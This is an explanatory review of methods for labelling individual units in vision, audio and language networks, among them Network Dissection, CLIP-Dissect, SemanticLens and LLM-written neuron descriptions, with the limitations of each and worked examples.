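A single label hides any other meanings a unit has, and the 0.04 cut-off does little to prevent this. Suppose a unit's masks exactly cover two concepts that never overlap and take up equal areas. Each concept makes up half of the union, so each has an IoU of 0.5. With n such concepts, each IoU is 1/n, so in principle a unit with 24 meanings could count as a detector of any one of them, with an IoU of about 0.042.

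The sanity checks show that the single label is too narrow. Compositional labels, which can join concepts with "or", partly correct this, but they still describe only the activations above the threshold.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much these strong activations matter. They set the units of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of prediction error, on every test picture. They added up the sizes of the changes, whether good or bad. The 0.2% of pictures that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. On average, a picture in the top 0.2% mattered seven or eight times as much as a typical picture, but there were too few of them to account for most of the effect.

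Network Dissection has the same limitation, because its masks cover only the top 0.5% of positions. Unit 136 in the last block of this ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its strongest activations and to dog-like animals at weaker ones. A method that uses only the strongest activations would miss the dogs. Switching off this "snow" unit to stop the network from relying on snow would probably also change its predictions for dogs. By contrast, unit 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so "bird" describes it fairly well throughout.

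A stricter test replaces a unit's real activations with those predicted from its label and measures the change in the network's loss. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always using the unit's average activation scores 0. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.017 in the last block of the ResNet-50. The method proposed by the researchers who ran the test, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, scored only 0.073, so even the better descriptions leave out most of what the unit contributes to the prediction.

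The same concern has shaped tests for language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) explains language-model units that have several meanings. To score an explanation, it measures the correlation between predicted and actual activations on text that it did not use to write the explanation.

### Are single units special?

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any pattern of activity might match one of them. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's fifth layer, as described earlier, replacing each unit with a random mixture of units, called a direction.

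Network Dissection considered two hypotheses. The first is that meaningful concepts lie along most directions, so a labelled unit is no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. This was the usual assumption at the time, because an earlier study had found no difference between single units and random mixtures. The second is that directions matching a concept are unusual, and training lines up concepts with individual units.

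The rotation multiplies the layer's activations f(x) for an image x by a random matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. Suppose a layer has only a lamp unit L and a bed unit B. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (L − B)/√2 and (L + B)/√2, neither of which detects lamps alone. The rotation loses no information, since adding the two and dividing by √2 gives back L. With 256 units, the squares of the weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and each original unit contributes little to the mixture.

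If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the original network computes g(f(x)). The rotated layer produces r = Qf(x). A new network can apply the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, before g, and its output is the same because g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)). If the first hypothesis were true, the number of distinct concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

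In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and on one trained on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations without anyone reversing the rotation. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the later ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

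These results rule out the first hypothesis for the layers tested. Most of the labels cannot be chance matches from a long list of concepts, because random directions produced far fewer matches with the same list.

The comparison used only random mixtures of units, so the results do not show that single units are the best directions. A particular mixture may match a concept better than any single unit does. The learned directions in ResNet18 that qualified as detectors, for instance, are mixtures of this kind. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify groups of units that jointly represent a concept.

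In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the choice of single units as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective unit can check whether the rest of the layer contains the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron that was selective for those details.

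### Switching units off

A unit can have a correct label but no effect on any prediction. For example, a unit might outline trees perfectly, so that its IoU with "tree" is 1, while its weight to every unit in the next layer is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. They cite evidence that language models encode sentence properties that their task does not require.

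The usual test, called ablation, is to force a unit to output zero, as in the ski resort experiment. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on scenes and ablated a unit that was active over beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

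Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments in reply to Morcos and colleagues, who had reported in 2018 that units selective for one class were no more important for overall accuracy than other units. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this finding but showed that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for such units. With 365 kinds of scene, a 23-point loss of accuracy on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected kind of scene more than removing a random direction did. This causal test supports the rotation result.

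The damage from removing one unit also depends on how the network was trained. When the researchers randomly switched off half of the fifth-layer units at each training step, the layer had far fewer concept detectors, and removing any one unit did much less harm. Such a network spreads its information over many units, so labelling them one by one explains less of it.

In the ski resort experiment, which used VGG-16, Bau and colleagues also measured accuracy over all scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts lowered it only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes 77.7% of the time, only 3.7 points less than before, but its accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy at telling that class from other scenes to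 53.0% on average across all 365 classes, again close to guessing. The researchers ranked the ski resort units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on other images, so the effect does not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

They chose these units by importance and looked at the labels afterwards. They tested the labels more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches, where they chose units by label. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. Switching on 20 "door" units could add a door to a building but almost never to the sky, so the effect of a labelled unit also depends on the surrounding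 part of the picture.

A unit's IoU is an unreliable sign of its importance. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a unit's best IoU and the damage to its worst-affected class. In VGG-16, units that were important to many classes tended to have higher IoUs than those important to one class or none. A unit's IoUs are more useful for predicting which class will be affected most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the IoUs of units from three AlexNets, and it correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38.7% of the units in two other AlexNets. Random guessing among hundreds of classes would almost never be right.

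When researchers ablate an attention head, a component of a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, so a small change in output may understate the head's usual contribution. Hu and colleagues add that a large change shows that a component matters but not what it does. They recommend stating the component's supposed role beforehand and using it to predict which outputs should change and which should not. If a unit detects beds, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms and hostels but not waterfalls. The results for the bed unit fit that prediction, but a unit that detects pillows could produce the same results.

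In language models, early evidence that labels identify causally important units was weak. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations written by GPT-4. On most tasks, units chosen using these explanations were no better for changing the model's behaviour than units chosen at random, and changing a single unit had no consistent effect in any task.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since found such a unit. It is active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of the examples, scaling its activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The researchers found the unit by tracing which units contributed most to the answer, then used its description to interpret the effect.

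## Where the concept labels come from and what can replace them

Network Dissection picks each unit's label from a list of concepts that people have marked in the probe images. Its score compares areas, so it needs dense labels, one for every pixel. These are slow to produce, and gaps in them lead to wrong or missing unit labels. Researchers have therefore replaced the human annotators with other neural networks, which make mistakes of their own.

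### Why every pixel needs a label

Suppose the probe images contain 10,000 pixels of dog, and a unit's masks cover 4,000 of them and nothing else. If annotators have marked all the dog pixels, the overlap is 4,000 pixels and the union is 10,000, so the IoU is 0.40, far above the 0.04 cut-off.

If annotators had marked only 3% of the dog pixels, spread evenly over the dogs, the label would cover 300 pixels, 120 of them inside the masks. The union would be 4,000 + 300 − 120 = 4,180 pixels, and the IoU would be 120/4,180, or 0.029. Network Dissection would miss the unit, although the unit detects dogs as well as before. With 5% of the pixels marked, the IoU would be 0.047, just enough to pass, and with half of them marked it would be 0.29. A clear detector can therefore still pass when many labels are missing, but its score depends on how thoroughly people marked the concept.

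Labels for whole pictures cause a different problem because they don't show where the concept is. Suppose the dogs appear in pictures with 100,000 pixels in total, and annotators label these pictures "dog" without outlining the animals. Every pixel in them counts as dog, so the unit's 4,000 active pixels give an IoU of 4,000/100,000, or 0.04, whether they show dogs or grass. A unit active on slightly more pixels in these pictures would pass the cut-off and count as a "dog detector" even if it were never active on a dog.

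### Broden

Bau and colleagues built Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset, by merging five existing collections and adding colour names.

| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Source | Area each label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 | ADE | whole picture |
| Objects | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context | marked pixels |
| Parts | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part | marked pixels |
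| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | marked pixels |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset | whole picture |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | generated automatically | every pixel |

The classes total 1,376, more than the 1,197 concepts used for scoring, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. To combine the collections, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

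Scenes and textures have labels only for whole pictures, so they have the same problem as the dogs without outlines. A unit counts as a "bedroom" detector only if its masks cover more than 4% of the area of the bedroom pictures, eight times their average coverage of 0.5%. The masks can lie anywhere in those pictures, such as on the bed, the wall or the window. A scene label therefore describes the pictures in which a unit is active, but not what it responds to in them.

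Network Dissection cannot find a concept that is missing from Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching such a concept will score badly, even if people would understand the concept easily. They also blame Broden's limited choice of colours and textures for the poor ratings of AlexNet's first-layer labels.

### How the probe dataset changes the labels

If the right concept is missing or rare, a unit may get the wrong label instead of none. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this by applying Network Dissection to a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. The table shows five of the 123.

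| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |

The labels for units 9 and 435 are closely related, but "pool table" and "horse" have nothing obvious in common. A unit with two unrelated labels might respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. However, a concept can also score low because it is rare in a dataset. Dogs, for instance, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal but only 0.5% in ADE20k.

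The researchers found the same sensitivity in TCAV, a method that represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activations. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one direction from each dataset. The two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They recommend using probe images similar to the network's training images, but admit that this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels.

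They also question whether networks use Broden's concepts to recognise scenes. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the features of a ResNet18, and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts, against 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, but toilets only 39.9% and showers 18.8%. A network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably doesn't rely on toilets alone. However, the scene network was trained on about 4,400 pictures per scene, while Broden has 491 for the average object, so the concepts may look harder to learn than they are.

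A longer list of concepts also makes an explanation harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a network's predictions with weighted lists of concepts and asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in each picture. With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Applying the weights to their answers gave the network's prediction, out of four classes, in about 64% of cases for both lengths. People who saw only example pictures of each class got 60.0% right in less time.

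The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts in one explanation. This limit doesn't rule out choosing each unit's single label from a longer list. But an explanation of a prediction that used the labels of all 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer would far exceed it.

### Segmentation models in place of annotators

A segmentation model is a network that assigns a concept to every pixel of a picture. Bau and colleagues used one in their 2020 paper, so they could probe a network with photographs that nobody had labelled. But someone still has to label pixels to train the segmentation model, and it recognises only the concepts it was trained on.

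*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) shows how this can fail. La Rosa and Gilpin used a segmentation model trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to label units in a network that identifies bird species. The labels contained general concepts such as "bird" and "animal". At the strongest activations, the labelled regions contained 67% of the average unit's active area, but the unit was active on only 3% of the labelled regions. A label like "bird" is true of these units but much too broad, because they may respond only to a wing or a particular colour.

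La Rosa and Gilpin's own method uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which accepts any list of words. Such a model builds on a network trained on captioned pictures, so it can mark concepts that nobody outlined for it. The user writes separate lists of concepts, such as species, colours and body parts, and the model assigns every pixel to one concept from each list. A search then combines up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not" to find the compositional label with the highest IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin also divide each unit's activations into five ranges and label each range separately, so their labels cover weaker activations that Network Dissection leaves out.

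They compared compositional labels based on human annotations, the COCO model and the open-vocabulary model. The table gives average IoUs for the strongest activations and ratings from 100 participants. For alignment, participants rated how many of a label's concepts appeared in the regions where the unit was active, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). For relevance, they rated how many concepts helped distinguish the network's classes. The bird photographs had no suitable human annotations, so the human-label method used ADE20k's pictures for both networks.

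| Network and measure | Human labels | COCO model | Open-vocabulary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes: IoU | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| Scenes: alignment | 3.53 | 3.10 | 3.53 |
| Scenes: relevance | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Birds: IoU | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Birds: alignment | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.32 |
| Birds: relevance | 1.51 | 2.59 | 4.30 |

The open-vocabulary model did about as well as human labels for scenes and gave much more relevant labels for birds. With ADE20k's pictures, units in the bird network had labels such as "pool table" and "car", which don't help identify birds. The COCO model got the best alignment rating for birds, probably because "bird" is correct for every picture.

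The IoUs are not strictly comparable, because the methods use different masks. If a segmentation model consistently mistakes one object for another, a unit can match the mistaken masks as well as correct ones. For the strongest activations in the scene network, the human-label and open-vocabulary methods agreed on only 56% of the concepts. Some disagreements were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases the segmentation model was wrong, as when it marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

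Memory limits the number of concepts because the segmentation model computes a score for every concept at each pixel before choosing one. La Rosa and Gilpin would ideally test the 10,000 most common English words. For a mask of 512 by 512 pixels, this would require 2.6 billion scores per picture, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per score.

The lists also have to be nearly complete. An open-vocabulary model has to assign each pixel to something on the list, so if an object is missing from the list, the model wrongly adds the object's pixels to another concept's mask. In Broden, such an object has no label. Adding "background" and "other" to the list helps with some segmentation models. Concepts on the same list must not overlap either, because each pixel can get only one label. If the list includes both "animal" and "cat", a pixel of a cat can't be labeled as both.

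Correcting a list of concepts is much easier than annotating pictures again. One unit in the scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20k has no such concept, and the unit's label was "trade name". La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and generated new masks, which gave a better label with a higher IoU. But a longer list also gives the search more chances to find a good match by accident, so a label found this way needs testing on new pictures.

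### CLIP-Dissect and the loss of location

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses no masks. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. The better the text fits the picture, the more similar their embeddings are.

CLIP-Dissect first computes how well every word on a list fits every probe image. It then records the unit's activation for each image and looks for the word that best fits the images with the highest activations. The score of a word c is

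score(c) = log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

Here B is the set of images that activate the unit most, E[p(c | B)] measures how well the word c fits those images as a group, and p(c) measures how well it fits images in general. λ controls the penalty for words that fit almost every image.

Suppose B consists of two images. "Animal" has a probability of 0.5 for each image, and "dog" has 0.4. Multiplying each label's probabilities across the two images gives 0.25 for "animal" and 0.16 for "dog". If "animal" has a probability of 0.25 for images in general and "dog" has 0.04, then with λ = 1 the scores are log(0.25/0.25) = 0 and log(0.16/0.04) = log 4. The unit gets the label "dog", although "animal" has a higher probability for both images.

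In practice, an image can belong to B to a degree, so each image contributes a factor of 1 + p(image in B) × (p(c | image) − 1). This factor is p(c | image) if the image certainly belongs to B, and 1 if it certainly doesn't, which leaves the product unchanged.

Any collection of pictures can serve as the probe dataset, and the concept list is usually the 20,000 most common English words. The method also works for units that have one value per picture instead of an activation map. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied it to a layer of 64 such units.

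CLIP-Dissect uses a single value per picture, which loses the location of the unit's response, so it can't easily separate things that usually appear together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives the example of a unit that responds to spider webs. Most pictures of webs also contain a spider, so methods based only on the most activating pictures labelled the unit "spider" or "garden spider". With pixel labels for both, an activation mask lying on the web would have shown that the unit responds to the web rather than the spider.

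A general word list also produces labels that are hard to check. Dorszewski and colleagues found that only 1,450 of the 20,000 words became labels in the networks they studied. These included "adorable", "itinerary", "firefox" and "slashdot". They cite a user study by CLIP-Dissect's inventors in which about 55–80% of the descriptions fitted and 20–30% of the units had no simple description.

### What CLIP-Dissect found in vision transformers

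Dorszewski and colleagues traced the shift from colours to objects in vision transformers. They also used another network to rate the visual complexity of the five pictures that activated each unit most. Average complexity rose steadily through the layers in three of the four transformers, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle, dipped and then rose again.

The training method affected the labels. In late layers of CLIP's own image network, about a quarter of the labelled units had labels for activities such as golf or cooking, possibly because captions often mention what people are doing. In the middle layers of a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, almost half of the labelled units had labels for textures and materials.

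The researchers then retrained three of the transformers on two narrower tasks, telling apart 200 bird species and telling apart eight types of blood cell. The late layers ended up with fewer different labels after either task. After training on blood cells, labels for colours and textures became more common, while labels for objects and activities became rarer. After training on birds, colour labels increased, but labels for animals, plants and other natural things increased only slightly.

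The probe images for this analysis were everyday photographs from ImageNet and Broden. The labels therefore describe how a blood-cell network responds to things like furniture and dogs, and its units may respond to something quite different in cells. Probing with pictures of cells instead would be easier with CLIP-Dissect than with Network Dissection because the pictures would need no labels, but the word list would need suitable medical terms.

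### SemanticLens

SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), partly restores the location information that CLIP-Dissect loses. It collects the pictures that activate a unit most, typically 30, traces which pixels contributed to each activation, and crops each picture to that region. A model such as CLIP turns each crop into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings represents the unit.

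To label the unit, SemanticLens compares this average with the embeddings of words chosen by the user. It subtracts the similarity to an empty text, which removes some background noise, and gives no label if no word fits well enough. It can also search for units by concept. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" found a unit that responded to hijabs and another that responded to people with dark skin. The network used the second unit to recognise steel drums.

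Units without a label can be as informative as those with one. Dreyer and colleagues examined the units that the network used to recognise oxen. Some matched no word on the researchers' list, but the researchers could see from the pictures that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. For more than half of these pictures, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions. A search limited to expected features of an ox, such as horns, would have missed this association.

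Averaging creates a new problem for units with several meanings. If half of the crops show snow and half show dogs, the average lies between the two and may be close to some unrelated word. To detect such cases, Dreyer and colleagues split the crops into two groups and measure how different the groups are. The results also depend on what CLIP can distinguish. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit for Angus or Hereford cattle and suggest that the network needs more training pictures of these breeds, but CLIP may not separate the breeds well enough for the method to find such a unit.

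### Contrasting pictures

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* extends SemanticLens to deal with things that appear together. For each picture that strongly activates a unit, it finds a similar one that activates the unit less than average. It then removes what the two have in common:

v = a − γ(a · b)b

Here a and b are the length-1 embeddings of the activating picture and the contrasting picture, and a · b measures their similarity. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove.

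Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A picture of a cat in a carton has the embedding a = (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a cat alone has b = (0, 1). The unit would get the label "cat" from a alone. The similarity a · b is 0.8, so with γ = 1, subtracting 0.8 × b from a gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and the label becomes "carton". The real method averages the results for 30 pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations.

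The researchers tested the labels on generated pictures and measured each unit's average activation as a share of its highest activation on real pictures. For a ResNet-50, labels made with contrasting pictures reached 34.4%, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens. The advantage was smaller over the whole range of activations. Averaged over four networks, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.242, compared with 0.237 for CLIP-Dissect. The weighted sums of concepts from Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 paper did best, with 0.276.

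Contrasting pictures can also help create the list of possible labels. For each of 200 units, the researchers gave the activating pictures to a vision-language model, which writes text about pictures, and asked for three labels. Only 390 of the 600 labels were distinct. When the model was also given the contrasting pictures, it produced 529 distinct labels.

Removing too much can destroy the concept itself. One unit responded to elephants, and its contrasting pictures showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed much of the meaning "animal", and the unit got the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

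This problem was worse for skin photographs, where the activating and contrasting pictures had an average similarity of 0.96. With only eight diagnoses as possible labels, full subtraction reached a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The method's highest correlation was 0.25, with γ = 0.5 and additional labels from GPT-5.2, which was given both sets of pictures. Another image-and-text model supplied the predictions for this test, and no dermatologist judged whether the labels were medically useful.

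## Labelling units in networks for sound, text, molecules and tables

Nothing in the IoU formula is specific to pictures. The regions it compares could just as well consist of seconds of sound, words or atoms. To use Network Dissection on another kind of data, a researcher needs three things:

- **Parts:** the input has parts that one can point to, such as pixels.
- **Labels:** people or software have marked the concepts on those parts, and not only on the input as a whole.
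- **Matching activations:** each unit has a separate activation for each part.

Photographs in Broden have labelled pixels, and the activation maps of a convolutional network line up with them. With other kinds of data, the labels, the activation maps or the alignment between them is often missing.

### Sound

A recording has parts, such as the second in which a dog barks, but labels for these parts are harder to get. In *AND* (Audio Network Dissection), Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) considered sound-event detectors, which mark when each sound starts and stops and could replace human annotators, as segmentation models do for pictures. They decided against this because the detectors available at the time were trained on small datasets and recognised too few kinds of sound.

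AND uses descriptions of whole clips instead:

1. The network under study processes every clip in the probe dataset, which gives one activation per clip for each unit.
2. A captioning model, SALMONN, writes a description of each clip.
3. A language model, Llama 2, summarises what the descriptions of the unit's strongest clips have in common, and does the same for its weakest clips.
4. AND deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. If every clip is free of noise, for example, "the sound is clear" appears in both summaries and tells us nothing about the unit.
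5. CLIP's text network turns the descriptions and a list of concepts into embeddings. For each concept, AND computes its similarity to every description and compares these values with the unit's activations. The concept with the best match becomes the label.

Suppose a unit's activations for four clips are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The clips' descriptions have similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "dog", and 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 to "rain". The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the "dog" values and 0.22 with the "rain" values, so the unit gets the label "dog".

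The researchers tested the matching step on the last layer of three networks that classify sounds into 50 classes. Each output unit stands for one class, so its correct label is known. They also tried two alternatives to matching descriptions. One uses CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, and the other uses Llama 2 to choose a concept that fits the summary.

| Network | Accuracy at classifying sounds | Correct labels: descriptions | Correct labels: CLAP | Correct labels: Llama 2 |
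|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| BEATs, all layers retrained | 89.8% | 76% | 74% | 52% |
| BEATs, last layer retrained | 84.8% | 58% | 46% | 16% |

The researchers attribute the lower results for BEATs to the network's mistakes, because a misclassified clip activates the wrong output unit. The results are also somewhat inflated, because the list of concepts consisted of the 50 classes and the researchers reported the best of five ways to compare the values for each method.

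No one knows the correct labels for units in the middle layers. Paid online workers struggled to describe what a group of clips had in common, so Wu, Lin and Weng rated the labels for 120 AST units themselves, listening to five highly activating clips for each unit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries averaged 3.49 and the concepts matched through descriptions averaged 3.24. The raters invented the method, and their ratings, like those based only on activating pictures, can't reveal labels that are too broad.

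An ablation test gave less favourable results. For each of the 50 classes, the researchers switched off all units whose labels included that class and measured how much the network's confidence fell. When the labels came from the wording of the summaries, AST's confidence fell by 10.7 for the class itself and 6.8 for the other classes. When the concepts were matched through descriptions, it fell by 7.2 and 7.4 respectively. The description-based method, which had labelled every output unit correctly, therefore failed to pick out the units in the rest of the network that mattered for a particular class.

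Like CLIP-Dissect, AND uses one value per input, so it can't tell which of two sounds in the same clip activates a unit.

### Rules about words

Software can label each word in a text as a noun, verb or adjective, but few texts have labels for what the words are about. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore built labels for text from simple properties that a computer can check. They first developed their method on images.

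Their method uses beam search to find compositional labels, which join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The search starts with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU for a unit. It then combines each with every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best combinations, and repeats these two steps until the labels reach a set length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 when each label was a single concept, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 when a label could combine up to ten concepts. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept label had an IoU of 0.17 and included pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

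Some of this increase is automatic, because the search can always keep a shorter label if a longer one is no better. Mu and Andreas therefore also inspected 128 of the units and their labels, and judged that 69% of these units detected a meaningful combination while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the meaningful units, 28 had a theme that the concept list did not contain. For example, the unit labelled "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails.

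Beam search can miss the best label if its components score poorly on their own. Checking every combination in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). That paper presents a method that always finds the label with the highest IoU.

For text, Mu and Andreas studied a network that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They examined a late layer, where each unit has one activation for the whole pair rather than one per word. A concept therefore has to be a statement about the pair, such as "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'". The concepts covered the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech, and the proportion of words the two sentences share.

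The IoU then counts sentence pairs instead of pixels. The table gives simplified versions of five rules.

| Unit | Main part of the rule | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | The hypothesis contains "nobody" | 0.465 |
| 15 | The hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" | 0.239 |
| 870 | The premise contains "man" but the hypothesis doesn't | 0.123 |
| 99 | The sentences share more than 75% of their words | 0.118 |
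| 473 | The premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" | 0.586 |

Unit 473 has the highest IoU, but Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Its rule is true for most pairs because almost every premise contains a noun. If a rule is true for all pairs, its IoU equals the share of pairs that activate the unit, so a unit active for 59% of the pairs would score 0.59 whatever it responds to. Such a rule can't produce a high score in Network Dissection, where every unit exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions. For text, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero, so scores are not comparable between units active for different shares of the pairs.

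When units with a high IoU were active, predictions tended to be more accurate in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but less accurate in the text network (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that a rule about single words is too simple for judging whether one sentence implies another, so a unit that follows such a rule closely is probably a shortcut.

Mu and Andreas used the rules to write sentences that mislead the network. The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", and the network answered correctly. When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the premise neither implied nor contradicted it, but the network answered "contradiction", as the rule for unit 39 suggests. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises the study for not checking whether the explanations reflect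 the network's real behaviour. The altered sentences are some evidence that they do, but Mu and Andreas wrote them by hand for a few units.

### Descriptions written by language models

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), reports that researchers studying language models have largely replaced fixed lists of concepts with descriptions written by another language model.

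The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activate a unit of the older model GPT-2 XL, together with the activations, and wrote a short description of what the unit responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the unit's activation for each token (a word or part of a word). The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

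Text now meets all three requirements in a way, with tokens as the parts, an activation of the unit for each token, and the predictions as labels. GPT-4 replaces the human annotator, so the score depends on GPT-4's mistakes as well as on the description. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units (0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found GPT-4's descriptions worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported high error rates even for the descriptions with the highest confidence.

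The scores are low partly because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now describe sparse features instead of single units. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many more components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component is a sparse feature, which researchers hope has a single meaning.

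In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good description score shows that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. For the largest model, the features of the random copies scored about the same as those of the trained model. The scores differed more for small models.

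However, the random copies' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained models' features responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe correctly. A high score can therefore mean that the description is right, but it doesn't show that the model has learned an interesting concept. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with the result from a random copy.

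Heap and colleagues used a test in which a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marks often reveals the answer in public data for this test. For GPT-2 small, passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and passages that did had 1.9. A rule that only counts the marks reached 96.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the two kinds of passage. The language models, which were given the description, reached 83.8%.

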